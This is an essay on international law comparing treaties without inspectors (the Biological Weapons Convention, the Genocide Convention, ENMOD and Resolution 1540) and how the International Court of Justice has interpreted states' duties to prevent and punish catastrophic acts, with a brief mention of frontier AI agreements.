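# Treaties without verification: duties to prevent and punish in agreements on catastrophic weapons and risks

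## What these treaties contain and what they leave out

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) each ban a whole class of weapon. Parties to the chemical treaty must declare any stocks they hold and the relevant parts of their chemical industry, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check these declarations on site. Parties to the biological treaty promise never to make or keep germ weapons and to stop anyone under their authority from doing so, but the treaty requires no declarations and gives no outside body the job of checking compliance.

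Like the Biological Weapons Convention, two other agreements make individual states responsible for stopping a catastrophic act and have no inspectorate. The Genocide Convention (1948) obliges states to prevent and punish genocide. The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which opened for signature in 1977, bans using the weather and other natural processes as weapons. The same design is one candidate for agreements on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time), where outsiders would also find it hard to check what states are doing.

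### The parts of an agreement

Each of these agreements starts from a prohibition, but some prohibit much more than others. The Geneva Protocol (*Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, 1925) bans only the use in war of poison gas and bacteriological weapons. A party may still develop, produce and stockpile both. The Biological Weapons Convention bans those earlier steps for biological weapons. ENMOD covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", and only damage to another state party (a state bound by the treaty), according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use of Environmental Modification Techniques*.

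A ban on governments does not by itself bind laboratories, companies or militias. Most of the agreements therefore also require national implementation, which means that each state acts at home through its own laws, penalties, licences and agencies. The fullest version is a prevent-and-punish duty, which obliges each state to stop a forbidden act from happening and to prosecute those who commit it. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention contains roughly the first half of this duty, prevention. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article-by-article summary, it requires national measures to "prohibit and prevent" germ weapons on a state's territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. ENMOD has a matching article, but under it the state takes the measures "it considers necessary", as quoted in a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross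 (ICRC 2026). The words "it considers" probably make inaction harder to challenge, since the state itself judges what is needed.

Verification means agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, by which parties or a treaty body check compliance. Compliance means conduct that matches what the treaty requires, whatever the reason, so a state that never wanted germ weapons complies as fully as one that fears the consequences of making them. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) describes a verification system, similar to the chemical treaty's, that negotiators drafted for the biological treaty in 2001 but never adopted. Declarations would have given a baseline of what each state had, visits would have checked whether the declarations were accurate, and investigations would have followed up suspected breaches. A new monitoring body, meaning a standing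 organisation with a mandate to collect and assess evidence of compliance, would have run the system. Instead, the parties have confidence-building measures, under which states exchange information to reduce suspicion but no one has the right to check it.

An agreement may also have a complaint procedure, which sets out where a party can take a suspected breach. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties undertake to consult one another, and any of them may ask the UN Security Council to investigate. A treaty can have a complaint procedure without any enforcement of its own, meaning measures that penalize a state for a breach or compel it to stop.

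The table compares five agreements without inspectors and, in the last two rows, two treaties that have them.

| Agreement | Forbidden act | Duty to prevent | Duty to punish | Who checks | Where complaints go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | "Use in war" of poison gas and bacteriological weapons | None | None | Nobody under the text | No procedure |
| Genocide Convention (1948) | Acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group | "To prevent and to punish" (Article I) | The same words | Nobody | International Court of Justice (Article IX); UN organs |
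| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining germ weapons | "Prohibit and prevent" (Article IV) | Not stated | Nobody | Consultation, then the Security Council (Articles V and VI) |
| ENMOD (1977) | Hostile use of environmental modification against another party | "Prohibit and prevent" (Article IV) | Not stated | Nobody; parties may call on a committee of experts | Consultation, then the Security Council (Article V) |
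| Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) | State support for non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | "Take and enforce effective measures" at home | "Adopt and enforce" laws against non-state actors | A committee receives states' own reports | No procedure; the committee reports to the Council |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Spread of nuclear weapons to states that lack them | No general duty to police private persons | None | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | IAEA board, which can report to the Security Council |
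| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | Yes, through national law | Yes, through criminal law | OPCW | OPCW, and the Security Council in grave cases |

Among the agreements without inspectors, only the Genocide Convention explicitly requires states to punish offenders. Readers can infer a duty to punish from the biological treaty and ENMOD, since a state can hardly "prohibit" germ weapons without some penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to pass criminal laws and also provides for inspectors. Its negotiators added verification to the domestic duty and did not treat either as a replacement for the other.

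The Geneva Protocol has the fewest parts of any agreement in the table, but it carried a crude sanction. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads it as a contract, because the parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". If one side in a war used gas, the other could lawfully respond with gas, and many governments said so in formal reservations when they joined. The biological and chemical treaties ended that right. Each party commits itself separately and "never under any circumstances", so the ban holds even after another party has broken it. For chemical weapons, the inspectorate in The Hague made up for some of the lost deterrent, but the biological treaty put very little in place of the threat of retaliation in kind.

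### Why the Genocide Convention belongs here

The Genocide Convention is more a criminal-law treaty than a disarmament one, but it states the duties to prevent and punish more plainly than any of the weapons treaties, and judges have spent years working out what those duties mean. Disarmament lawyers have little other guidance on what "prevent" could require of a state.

The Genocide Convention's drafters settled less than its wording suggests. Mashkovich (2026), in *Bystanders No More*, recounts that the phrase "to prevent and to punish" drew attention at once because it required states to use the means available to them before the killing, not just hold trials afterwards. Delegates with the Holocaust fresh in memory broadly agreed on that, but they did not specify how far the duty went, what forms of intervention it allowed, or what a state should do when the threat arose in another country.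 They also left political and cultural groups out of the definition of genocide, partly out of concern for national sovereignty.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has filled much of the gap since 2007. It has treated prevention as a matter of due diligence, which means a state must make the efforts it reasonably can and is judged on its effort and capacity, not on the result alone. It has also treated the treaty's core duties as obligations erga omnes partes, which each party owes to all the others, so any party may complain of a breach. According to a United Nations factsheet (2023), the duty to prevent extends to acts outside a state's own borders, and the treaty has 153 parties.

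For much of the Cold War the convention was nearly dormant, meaning that it was legally in force but states hardly used its procedures. Mashkovich notes that states dealt with the mass killings in Cambodia outside its framework, if they dealt with them at all. Its revival, or return to use in courts, diplomacy or national law, began in the 1990s after the mass killings in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia.

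The comparison with weapons is limited because mass killing usually leaves survivors, graves and refugees, while a covert laboratory may leave nothing outsiders can see. The court's reasoning about the duties probably applies to weapons treaties better than any lesson about detection.

### Resolution 1540

The weapons treaties bind states but not terrorist groups, a gap that terrorism had made hard to ignore by the early 2000s. In 2003, US President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that his government would ask the Security Council to make states criminalise the spread of weapons of mass destruction by private groups. According to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament advocacy group Reaching Critical Will, the Council's five permanent members then discussed an American draft among themselves for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members.

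The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, so the resolution binds every UN member without signature or ratification. States must not support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire, move or use the weapons, and forbid others to help or finance them. They must also secure and account for dangerous materials, guard their borders and control exports, with "appropriate criminal or civil penalties" for breaking the export rules.

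The resolution sets out the duty to act at home in far more detail than the Biological Weapons Convention does, and it applies to states that never joined that treaty. But its target is narrower, because it defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which leaves a government's own secret weapons programme almost entirely outside it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, also expected the resolution to affect mainly non-state actors, if states carried out their obligations.

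The Security Council also created a committee to report on implementation, at first for no more than two years, and asked states to send it a first report within six months. The committee may call on outside expertise, but the resolution gives it no power to inspect, so it works largely from what states report about themselves. A saving clause in the resolution protects the rights and duties of parties to three treaties, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the responsibilities of two organisations, the IAEA and the OPCW. It names no organisation for the biological weapons treaty because that treaty had none.

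### Why the negotiators left verification out

The best-documented reason the biological treaty lacks verification is that Britain, which proposed the treaty, thought checking could not work. *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) recounts that Britain had suggested a separate ban in a 1968 working paper. On 10 July 1969 the minister Fred Mulley presented a full draft to the disarmament conference in Geneva, together with a draft Security Council resolution, as he told the House of Commons later that month (Hansard, 1969). In the Geneva speech, which Feakes quotes, Mulley called verification in the usual sense "simply not possible in the field of biological warfare". Potential weapons agents are generally indistinguishable from those that medicine needs, and a militarily significant quantity could be produced in a building no bigger than "a small house or large garage".

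The same argument had already been made in 1920, when the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, asked a commission of military officers about poison gas. According to Zanders, the officers answered that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani argued that preventing the use of gas required preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than preventing the manufacture of guns and ammunition. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did not restrict manufacture.

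Infeasibility is only part of the explanation. The British draft of 1969 was stronger than the final treaty in several places, and Feakes gives investigations of alleged use as an example. Investigating a reported attack is much easier than searching every laboratory in a country, and in 1987 the UN set up a mechanism to do this, with the Geneva Protocol as its legal basis. The negotiators therefore weakened a part of the system that could have worked, probably for political reasons.

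Sovereignty is the obvious possible explanation for the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a verification system. A paper for the convention's first review conference, in 1980, stated that the parties had understood "from the very beginning" that it would rest on national means of verification. On that reading, each state is responsible both for complying and for checking its own compliance. The paper was written eight years after the convention was signed, and it may overstate how much states had agreed. Some key states stayed out when the convention entered into force in 1975, saying its provisions were inadequate.

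Historians often add that armies saw little military use in germ weapons, which act slowly and spread unpredictably. The United States renounced its own in 1969, before any treaty obliged it to. If a state gains nothing by cheating, other states lose little by not checking. The British statements do not fit this explanation well. Mulley spoke of militarily significant quantities, and a government spokesman in the House of Lords thought that dealing with biological agents was perhaps more necessary than dealing with chemical ones, because of the consequences of their use. The Soviet Union evidently saw some value in germ weapons too, since it went on to run a large secret programme.

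Concern about secrecy is easier to document in later debates than in those of 1969 to 1972. In a paper written after 2017, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned that a broad range of ineffective inspections could threaten national security and confidential commercial information. Vaccine makers and defence laboratories have long held such secrets, so the worry may well have existed earlier. By contrast, in 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, wanted scientists to publicise their research on war gases fully, because he thought weapons everyone understood would become impracticable.

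According to Hansard, the government's spokesman told the Lords that Britain also expected more progress by treating biological and chemical weapons separately. Under the draft, states would promise to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. The biological ban opened for signature within three years of Mulley's speech, while the chemical ban, which provides for inspectors, did not open until 1993.

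States agreed on ENMOD even faster, for reasons that had little to do with inspection. In 1972 it became public that the United States had seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos to lengthen the monsoon and make roads impassable, and the US Senate called for a treaty the following year. The United States and the Soviet Union tabled identical drafts in August 1975. The General Assembly approved the text in December 1976, by 96 votes to 8 with 30 abstentions. Vöneky (2020), in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*, attributes the speed to agreement between the superpowers and to the Biological Weapons Convention, which served as a model. She compares the two treaties article by article and finds nearly identical core rules and similar clauses on implementation and disputes. ENMOD probably lacks inspectors because its model did. It now has 78 parties, who last met in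 1992.

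## The duty to prevent

The Genocide Convention leaves open how much a state must do to prevent genocide. The International Court of Justice (2007) gave the first detailed answer in Bosnia v. Serbia, and quoted that answer in a 2025 opinion on climate change.

The case came out of the war that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia. In July 1995 the army of the Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' self-declared state, captured the enclave of Srebrenica and killed the Muslim men it found there. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that over 7,000 people were killed, and that the case was the first in which one country sued another under the convention. Bosnia had filed its claim in March 1993, before the massacre. It accused Serbia of genocide across Bosnia, but the judges found genocide only at Srebrenica.

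### How Serbia broke the duty without committing genocide

The court dealt with three main accusations in turn.

| Accusation | What Bosnia had to show | Result | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing genocide | The killers were organs of the Serbian state, or acted on its instructions or under its effective control | Not shown | 13 to 2 |
| Complicity | Serbia gave aid while knowing that the killers meant to destroy the group | Not shown | 11 to 4 |
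| Failing to prevent | Serbia knew or should have known of a serious risk, had means to act and manifestly did not use them | Breach | 12 to 3 |

The International Court of Justice rejected the accusation that Serbia committed genocide at Srebrenica because it did not find that Serbia controlled the killers. Some members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided to kill the men there without instructions from Belgrade. The court also rejected the accusation of complicity. Serbia had given the army political, military and financial support for years, and the killers used some of those resources, but an accomplice must at least know that the people it helps intend to destroy a group. The decision was made shortly before the killing, most of which happened between 13 and 16 July, and Bosnia could not prove conclusively that the Serbian government heard of it in time.

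A failure to prevent genocide is easier to prove, because an omission is enough and the state need not have been certain that genocide would occur. The International Court of Justice held that the duty to act begins when a state learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it. The state must then use whatever means it has that are likely to deter the suspects, as far as the circumstances allow. It need not succeed, but it must employ "all means reasonably available", and it is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power that might have helped.

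How much the duty requires depends on the state's capacity to influence the people who may commit genocide. The judges said this capacity depends partly on the state's distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links with those people. They added that a state may act only as international law permits, so the duty does not by itself authorise an invasion. Asking the UN to step in does not fulfil the duty. A state also cannot defend itself by showing that its own efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have prevented the genocide.

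The International Court of Justice found that Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serbs unlike that of any other party to the convention. The evidence of what Serbia's leaders knew was more mixed. Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, visited President Slobodan Milošević on 14 July and pressed him to get aid workers and the Red Cross into Srebrenica, but the killing had already begun. The American general Wesley Clark testified that Milošević later told him he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this". Milošević denied saying it. The court also relied on the Serbian leaders' knowledge of the hatred in the region, and concluded that they could hardly have missed the serious risk once the army had decided to occupy the enclave.

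The judges did not have to decide how much effort would have been enough, because Serbia pleaded that it had been powerless and could not point to a single initiative it had taken. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, notes that courts usually work out the content of such duties through their decisions, but that here the court declined to do so and limited responsibility to manifest breaches. The judgment therefore gives governments little guidance on whether a minimal effort, such as a few telephone calls, would fulfil the duty.

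The International Court of Justice declared that Serbia had broken the Genocide Convention and treated that declaration as sufficient redress for Bosnia. It refused compensation by 13 votes to 2 because the evidence did not make it sufficiently certain that Serbian action would have averted the genocide. Whether such action would have worked had made no difference to the finding of breach, but it decided whether Serbia had to pay. The reasoning is consistent, but it lets states neglect the duty with little risk of having to pay compensation, especially when their influence is real but uncertain.

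### The rule that the act must occur

Under the 2007 judgment, a state can break its duty to prevent only if genocide, or another act on the convention's list, actually takes place. The International Court of Justice took this rule from the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that drafts statements of general international law. The Commission says a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event "when the event occurs". The duty starts earlier, when the risk becomes known. If a government ignores a grave risk and none of the listed acts takes place, it has done wrong in any ordinary sense, but no one can hold it responsible.

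Holding a state responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if one occurs has some merit, because judges can assess what the state knew and could have done about an actual event. Otherwise, they would have to estimate how likely a massacre had been when none took place and decide what a distant government should have done about it, and almost any state could face such a claim over almost any crisis.

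The rule suits crimes that leave survivors and a functioning court. It works poorly for a single event large enough to destroy the victims' state, the negligent state or the courts, because no claim exists before the event and there may be nobody left to bring one afterwards. It also gives states only a weak incentive to prevent smaller disasters that are rare. If a state tolerates a one per cent chance of catastrophe each year, about a century will pass, on average, before anyone can hold it responsible, and the ministers who took the risk will be dead by then.

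The Genocide Convention slightly reduces the problem. Its list of punishable acts includes conspiracy, incitement and attempt, so the "event" can come before the killing. Judges can also issue binding orders while a case is pending. In April 1993 the International Court of Justice ordered Yugoslavia, which then included Serbia, to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide. The order was in force when the Bosnian Serb army took Srebrenica, and in 2007 the court found that Serbia had also violated the order, again without awarding any money. The court later issued a similar order in The Gambia v. Myanmar.

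Treaty drafters can also get round the rule by writing duties that a state breaches simply by failing to act. Resolution 1540 requires states to pass and enforce laws against private weapons programmes. A state with no such law is already in breach, even if nobody on its territory has ever considered making a weapon. Outsiders can also spot a missing law without visiting a laboratory, since laws are normally public. But a state may pass a good law and never enforce it, which is much harder to see from abroad.

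### The general duty to prevent cross-border harm

Customary international law also requires states to prevent harm, even where no treaty does. Its rules bind all states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal, ruling on fumes from a Canadian smelter that drifted into the United States, held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury in another. In 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Later cases developed this into a duty to prevent significant environmental harm, including harm to areas that no state controls.

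The court restated the duty in its advisory opinion on climate change of July 2025, which the United Nations has published. Advisory opinions do not bind states, though governments and lower courts treat them as authoritative statements of the law. The opinion repeats the 2007 formula about conduct and result and then goes into far more detail about what due diligence involves:

- A state must have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover private operators as well as public ones, and must watch that the system works.
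- It must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is.
- It may not disregard plausible indications of risk because the science is uncertain.
- It must assess risky activities, and in some cases notify and consult the states they could affect.
- Richer and better-equipped states must do more, and a state's obligations grow as its capacity does, but limited means do not excuse undue delay.

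For the climate, the court called the standard "stringent" because the risk is indisputably established, urgent and shared by every state. Under the more general scale in the United Nations text, the required effort rises with the probability and seriousness of harm. It is uncertain how this would apply to an engineered epidemic. The harm could hardly be more serious, but experts disagree widely about its probability, and a government could argue that the "stringent" standard rested on a scientific consensus that other dangers lack. The passage on plausible indications of risk is probably the best answer to that argument. It is also unclear whether disease among people counts as harm to the environment. If it does not, the older cases may still cover it, since the smelter tribunal spoke of injury to persons as well as to property.

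The opinion appears to depart from the 2007 rule on breach. According to the United Nations text, a state that does not exercise due diligence commits a wrongful act, and a finding of responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to the state "whether the act causes harm or not". Harm matters only when a claimant seeks reparation, so on this reading a state is in breach as soon as it fails to exercise due diligence.

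The two positions may be compatible. In 2007 the court said that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention alone, and that duties to prevent vary with their wording and with the acts to be prevented. The climate judges did not consider a true near miss, because they found that emissions were already causing significant harm. It is therefore uncertain how the court would treat a state that took a grave risk but caused no harm, though a claimant in such a case could now cite recent language in its support.

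The opinion keeps the strict test for compensation from Bosnia v. Serbia, under which a claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the claimant's loss. The court added that the test is flexible and that no state is excused because others contributed to the same damage, but it would not presume the causal link.

The opinion also holds states responsible for failing to regulate private actors, which matters a good deal for laboratories. Some governments had argued that companies' emissions were not acts of the state, but under the opinion nobody has to show that a company acted on the state's behalf. The effect is similar to that of the 2007 judgment, which held Serbia responsible for its own inaction and not for the Bosnian Serb army's crimes.

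### The two Articles IV

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take "any necessary measures", while Article IV of ENMOD requires "any measures it considers necessary". Both leave the legal form to each state's constitution, so one state may use a criminal code and another a licensing regulation.

Under the biological treaty, one party can argue that another failed to take a necessary measure, and an impartial reader could in principle decide who is right. ENMOD lets each party judge for itself which measures are necessary. This discretion is not quite unlimited, because states must perform treaties in good faith, and a government that never considered the matter cannot claim to have decided that no measures were necessary. But a complainant has to challenge the government's honesty, which is much harder than challenging its policy.

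The duty to take "necessary" measures more plausibly requires due diligence than guaranteed success, because no government can promise that nobody on its territory will ever commit a crime. But no international court has ruled on the point, and one could argue that a state has not taken every necessary measure if a company makes a germ weapon despite reasonable controls. The duty to "prohibit" is stricter, because any government can pass a law, and a state that has not done so has little excuse.

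The biological treaty also limits the damage done by the rule that a state is liable for failing to prevent an event only if the event occurs. It forbids developing and producing the weapons, so the event occurs when someone starts to make one, perhaps years before anyone falls ill. ENMOD's central ban is on hostile use, so a private group that only builds equipment has probably not done what the treaty forbids. The rule can therefore have little effect on one treaty and severely weaken another, depending on how early the forbidden act comes.

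### How far the duty binds outside states

Both Articles IV apply only within a state's territory, jurisdiction or control, but the duty to prevent genocide extends further. The International Court of Justice said in 2007 that it falls on any party with the power to help restrain a genocide "in any degree". A state with no troops or nationals involved may therefore still have a duty if it has some influence over those who are involved.

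Critics have found this reliance on influence alarmingly vague. Influence varies in degree and changes with each government, and it lacks the borders and long body of case law that define jurisdiction. A great power with trade, loans and bases everywhere would seem to have duties everywhere. The requirement that a failure be manifest limits the duty, and the only state the court has so far found in breach had exceptionally close links to the killers.

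Nicaragua tried to extend the duty to an arms supplier. In March 2024 it sued Germany, arguing that by sending weapons to Israel and suspending funding for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, Germany was helping genocide in Gaza and failing to prevent it. Germany denied this and said it had licensed very few weapons of war since the early weeks of the conflict. On 30 April 2024 the International Court of Justice declined, by 15 votes to 1, to issue interim orders against Germany. It also declined to dismiss the case and reminded all states of their obligations when they supply arms to a party in a conflict. The court gave Germany until July 2026 to file its written defence, so a final judgment is probably still some way off.

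A supplier can exert influence by stopping its supplies, and under the 2007 test it need only have been aware of a serious risk. The harder obstacle for Nicaragua is the rule that the act must occur. To find that Germany failed to prevent genocide, the judges would first have to find that genocide had occurred, and Germany has objected that they cannot judge Israel's conduct in a case to which Israel is not a party. Other bystanders could raise the same objection whenever the main wrongdoer is outside the court's jurisdiction.

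The weapons treaties deal with suppliers through a separate promise not to "assist, encourage or induce" others to do what the treaty forbids. Vöneky compares the clauses containing this promise in each treaty. A state that sells fermenters to a germ weapons programme may break the promise, but a state does not break it merely by knowing about the programme and keeping quiet.

### A warning about a laboratory

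Suppose a neighbouring country warns a government that a private company on the government's territory is growing a dangerous virus for which the company has no peaceful use. The Biological Weapons Convention covers this case directly. The Genocide Convention and ENMOD do not, so to compare the three treaties, we consider what would follow if a treaty on pathogens had used their wording.

The warning largely settles the question of knowledge. Under the 2007 test, the government need not be certain, and a credible, specific warning is enough to show a serious risk. Leaving the warning unread is no defence, because the test includes what the government should have known. Under the climate opinion, a government that receives plausible indications of a risk must also find out more. If the warning is vague, or comes from a hostile neighbour with a history of false accusations, the government's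 duty is probably to investigate first and then act on what it finds.

A government's capacity to prevent violations on its own territory is seldom in doubt. The police, the courts and the tax office can all act against the company, so this government has far more control over it than Serbia had over an army in another country. A poor state may have no scientists who can tell a vaccine strain from a weapon, and under the climate opinion this lowers what others can expect of it. But such a state could ask the World Health Organization or a friendly government for help, and failing to ask would be hard to excuse.

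The government can send inspectors, suspend the company's licence, secure or destroy the cultures, and trace anything the company has shipped. The customary duty may also require it to notify neighbouring states if an outbreak could reach them. Arresting those responsible would help stop the work, but whether the state must prosecute them is a separate question.

Now suppose the government does nothing. Whether it has broken its duty depends on the wording and on what the company does next.

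| Wording | The company gives up before making anything | The company makes the virus but none escapes | The virus escapes and spreads abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention's "undertake to prevent", attached to a ban on release | No breach | No breach | Breach, if the failure was manifest |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Breach if the state had no law or controls; otherwise arguable | Breach | Breach |
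| ENMOD's "measures it considers necessary", attached to a ban on making the virus | Breach only if the government acted in bad faith | The same | The same |
| General duty to prevent cross-border harm | Probably a breach, on the 2025 reading | Probably a breach | Breach |

The middle column matters most in practice because it covers the period when someone could still prevent the disaster. Under the Genocide Convention's wording, the neighbour that sent the warning has no claim at that stage, however reckless the government has been, but it has a strong one under the biological treaty. Under ENMOD's wording, the government can reply that it considered a telephone call to the company sufficient, and the neighbour would have to prove that nobody in the ministry believed this.

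Article IV of the biological treaty does not require the neighbour to act, since the laboratory is outside its territory and control. Under the 2007 reading of "prevent", however, sending the letter may not be enough, and the neighbour may have to cut off any equipment or electricity it supplies to the company.

If the virus escaped, claimants would find it easier to win compensation than Bosnia did. The judges in 2007 could not say whether Mladić would have obeyed Belgrade. A company with one building and a few dozen staff could not have defied the police, so a court could conclude fairly safely that a raid in the week of the warning would have stopped the work. The claimants would still have to show that the outbreak came from that laboratory, and a government that never sent inspectors would have no records to help them.

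## The duty to punish

Suppose the police raid the company that was growing the virus and arrest its director. A court can convict him only if the state has already defined the crime and set a penalty for it. The court also needs jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over the case. States normally claim it over acts on their own territory, and many also claim it over acts their nationals commit abroad. Some claim it over any suspect present in the country, whatever his nationality and wherever he acted. The authorities must then investigate and either try the director or extradite him to another state for trial.

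A gap at any step can leave the director free. If he did the work in one country and moved to another before the police came, the courts in the second country may have no law that lets them try him.

### Where each treaty stops

The Genocide Convention covers the early steps well. Article III lists the punishable acts, and Article IV requires punishment whether the offenders are "constitutionally responsible rulers, public officials or private individuals". Article V obliges each party to pass the necessary laws, with "effective penalties". Article VI is much narrower. It provides for trial in the state where the act took place, or by an international criminal court whose authority the states concerned have accepted. A state where a suspect is merely hiding has no duty to try him, and has to extradite him only in accordance with its existing laws and treaties.

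The state where a genocide happened therefore has the main duty to punish it, and its government has often organised the killing. In Bosnia v. Serbia, the International Court of Justice confirmed the narrow reading, holding that Serbia did not have to try the Srebrenica killers itself because the killings took place in Bosnia. But Serbia had accepted the authority of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the judges found by 14 votes to 1 that Serbia broke the convention by failing to hand over Ratko Mladić.

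The Biological Weapons Convention binds states, so a scientist who makes a germ weapon commits an offence only if a national law applies to him. Meselson and Robinson (2004), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, compare it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state's criminal laws must also cover its own nationals anywhere in the world. Neither treaty deals with extradition or obliges a state to claim jurisdiction over a foreigner who made such weapons elsewhere and now lives on its territory. ENMOD requires even less, since each party decides whether it needs a criminal law at all.

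### Extradite or prosecute

Later treaties deal with suspects who move abroad. Under the rule of *aut dedere aut judicare*, "extradite or prosecute", a state that finds a suspect on its territory must hand him over or put his case to its own prosecutors. The idea is much older than the treaties, and in discussing it the International Law Commission cites Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century Dutch jurist. It is doubtful whether the rule binds states that have not agreed to it in a treaty. The United States told the UN in 2013 that customary law contains no such duty.

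The Convention against Torture (1984) contains the duty to prosecute or extradite suspects. The leading judgment on it is the International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), usually called Belgium v. Senegal. The case concerned Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990. Victims accused his government of large-scale torture and killings. Senegal gave him asylum after his overthrow, and he lived in Dakar.

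Senegal's handling of the case shows that a prosecution can fail at many steps. Victims filed a complaint in Dakar in January 2000, but two Senegalese courts held that they lacked jurisdiction because Senegal had never passed the necessary law. Belgium asked for Habré's extradition in 2005, and a Dakar court ruled that a former head of state was immune. Senegal referred the matter to the African Union the next day, and the Union told Senegal to try him "on behalf of Africa". Senegal amended its criminal law in 2007 and its constitution in 2008, then said that it could not afford the trial. In 2010 a West African regional court ruled that only a special international tribunal could try him.

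Belgium had sued Senegal in 2009. In July 2012 the International Court of Justice found, by 14 votes to 2 on each point, that Senegal had failed to open an inquiry in time and had failed to submit the case for prosecution. The judgment settles several questions about how the duty works:

- A state must pass the necessary criminal law as soon as the treaty binds it. By waiting until 2007, Senegal had delayed everything that followed.
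- The inquiry must begin as soon as the authorities have reason to suspect someone on their territory. For Habré that was the complaint of 2000 at the latest, and a hearing that only established his identity and told him the accusations was not an inquiry.
- The duty to prosecute exists even if no other state asks for the suspect. Extradition is an option that relieves a state of the duty.
- Lack of money, a state's own laws and a referral to a regional organisation do not excuse delay.
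- The duty is owed to every party to the treaty, so Belgium could sue without proving any special injury.

Senegal's duty covered only torture committed after June 1987, when the treaty took effect there, although Senegal was free to prosecute earlier acts. A state also fulfils the duty simply by submitting the case to its prosecutors, who may decide that the evidence is too weak. This protects the prosecutors' independence, but it could also help a government quietly drop a case.

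The judgment led Senegal and the African Union to set up a special court in Dakar. In 2016, more than 25 years after Habré lost power, the court convicted him and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

States applied the same model to weapons in the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (2005). Each party must make it a crime to possess radioactive material, or to build a nuclear device, with the intent to kill or cause serious injury. It must investigate a suspect who may be on its territory, and extradite him or submit his case to prosecutors "without exception whatsoever", which leaves terrorists few places to escape prosecution. But the convention does not cover what a state's armed forces do in their official duties where other international law governs it, and it does not address whether states may use nuclear weapons. Officials in a government weapons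 programme therefore face little risk of prosecution under it.

| Agreement | Crime and penalties | Whom the courts must be able to try | Duty to investigate | Trial or extradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Required | People who acted on the state's territory | Not spelled out | Trial where the act took place, or before an international court |
| Biological Weapons Convention | "Prohibit and prevent"; no mention of penalties | Not stated | None | None |
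| ENMOD | Whatever the state "considers necessary" | Not stated | None | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Required | People on its territory, and its own nationals anywhere | None for individual suspects | Legal assistance, but no duty to extradite |
| Convention against Torture | Required | Also any suspect present whom it does not extradite | Immediately | Extradite or submit to prosecutors |
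| Nuclear terrorism convention | Required | The same | On receiving information about a suspect | The same |

### The Harvard Sussex draft

The Harvard Sussex Program, a private research partnership directed by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and Julian Robinson of the University of Sussex, tried to give biological and chemical weapons the same treatment. It began drafting a criminal-law treaty in 1996 and worked on it with legal experts at workshops over the next two years. Meselson and Robinson started from the fact that weapons result from decisions by individuals, including officials, suppliers and scientists.

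Their draft would make it an international crime for any person knowingly to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use a biological or chemical weapon. It would also be a crime to build a production facility, order or assist the work, or threaten to use such weapons. Each party would have to claim jurisdiction over any suspect on its territory, investigate reports of his presence, detain him if the facts justified it, and extradite or prosecute him. A reasonable belief that the conduct was not prohibited would be a defence. Holding public office or following orders would not, so the draft, unlike the nuclear terrorism convention, would cover people in government programmes.

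The drafters saw three weaknesses in relying on national laws alone. Countries define the crime differently, which makes cooperation between their courts difficult. A national statute also carries less moral weight than a law against a crime that all states condemn, like piracy. And a state's laws would usually not apply to a foreigner who had helped make germ weapons in another country, even if that country chose not to prosecute him.

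The third argument is the most persuasive, but convictions would still be hard to win. The draft takes its definition from the Biological Weapons Convention, under which an agent counts as a weapon if its type and quantity have no peaceful justification. Diplomats can accept such a vague test, but a prosecutor would have to prove the lack of a peaceful purpose beyond reasonable doubt, often without access to evidence held in a foreign laboratory. The defence of reasonable belief could also protect junior scientists whose superiors had told them the work was defensive. Meselson and Robinson accepted that the text might need changes before criminal courts could apply it.

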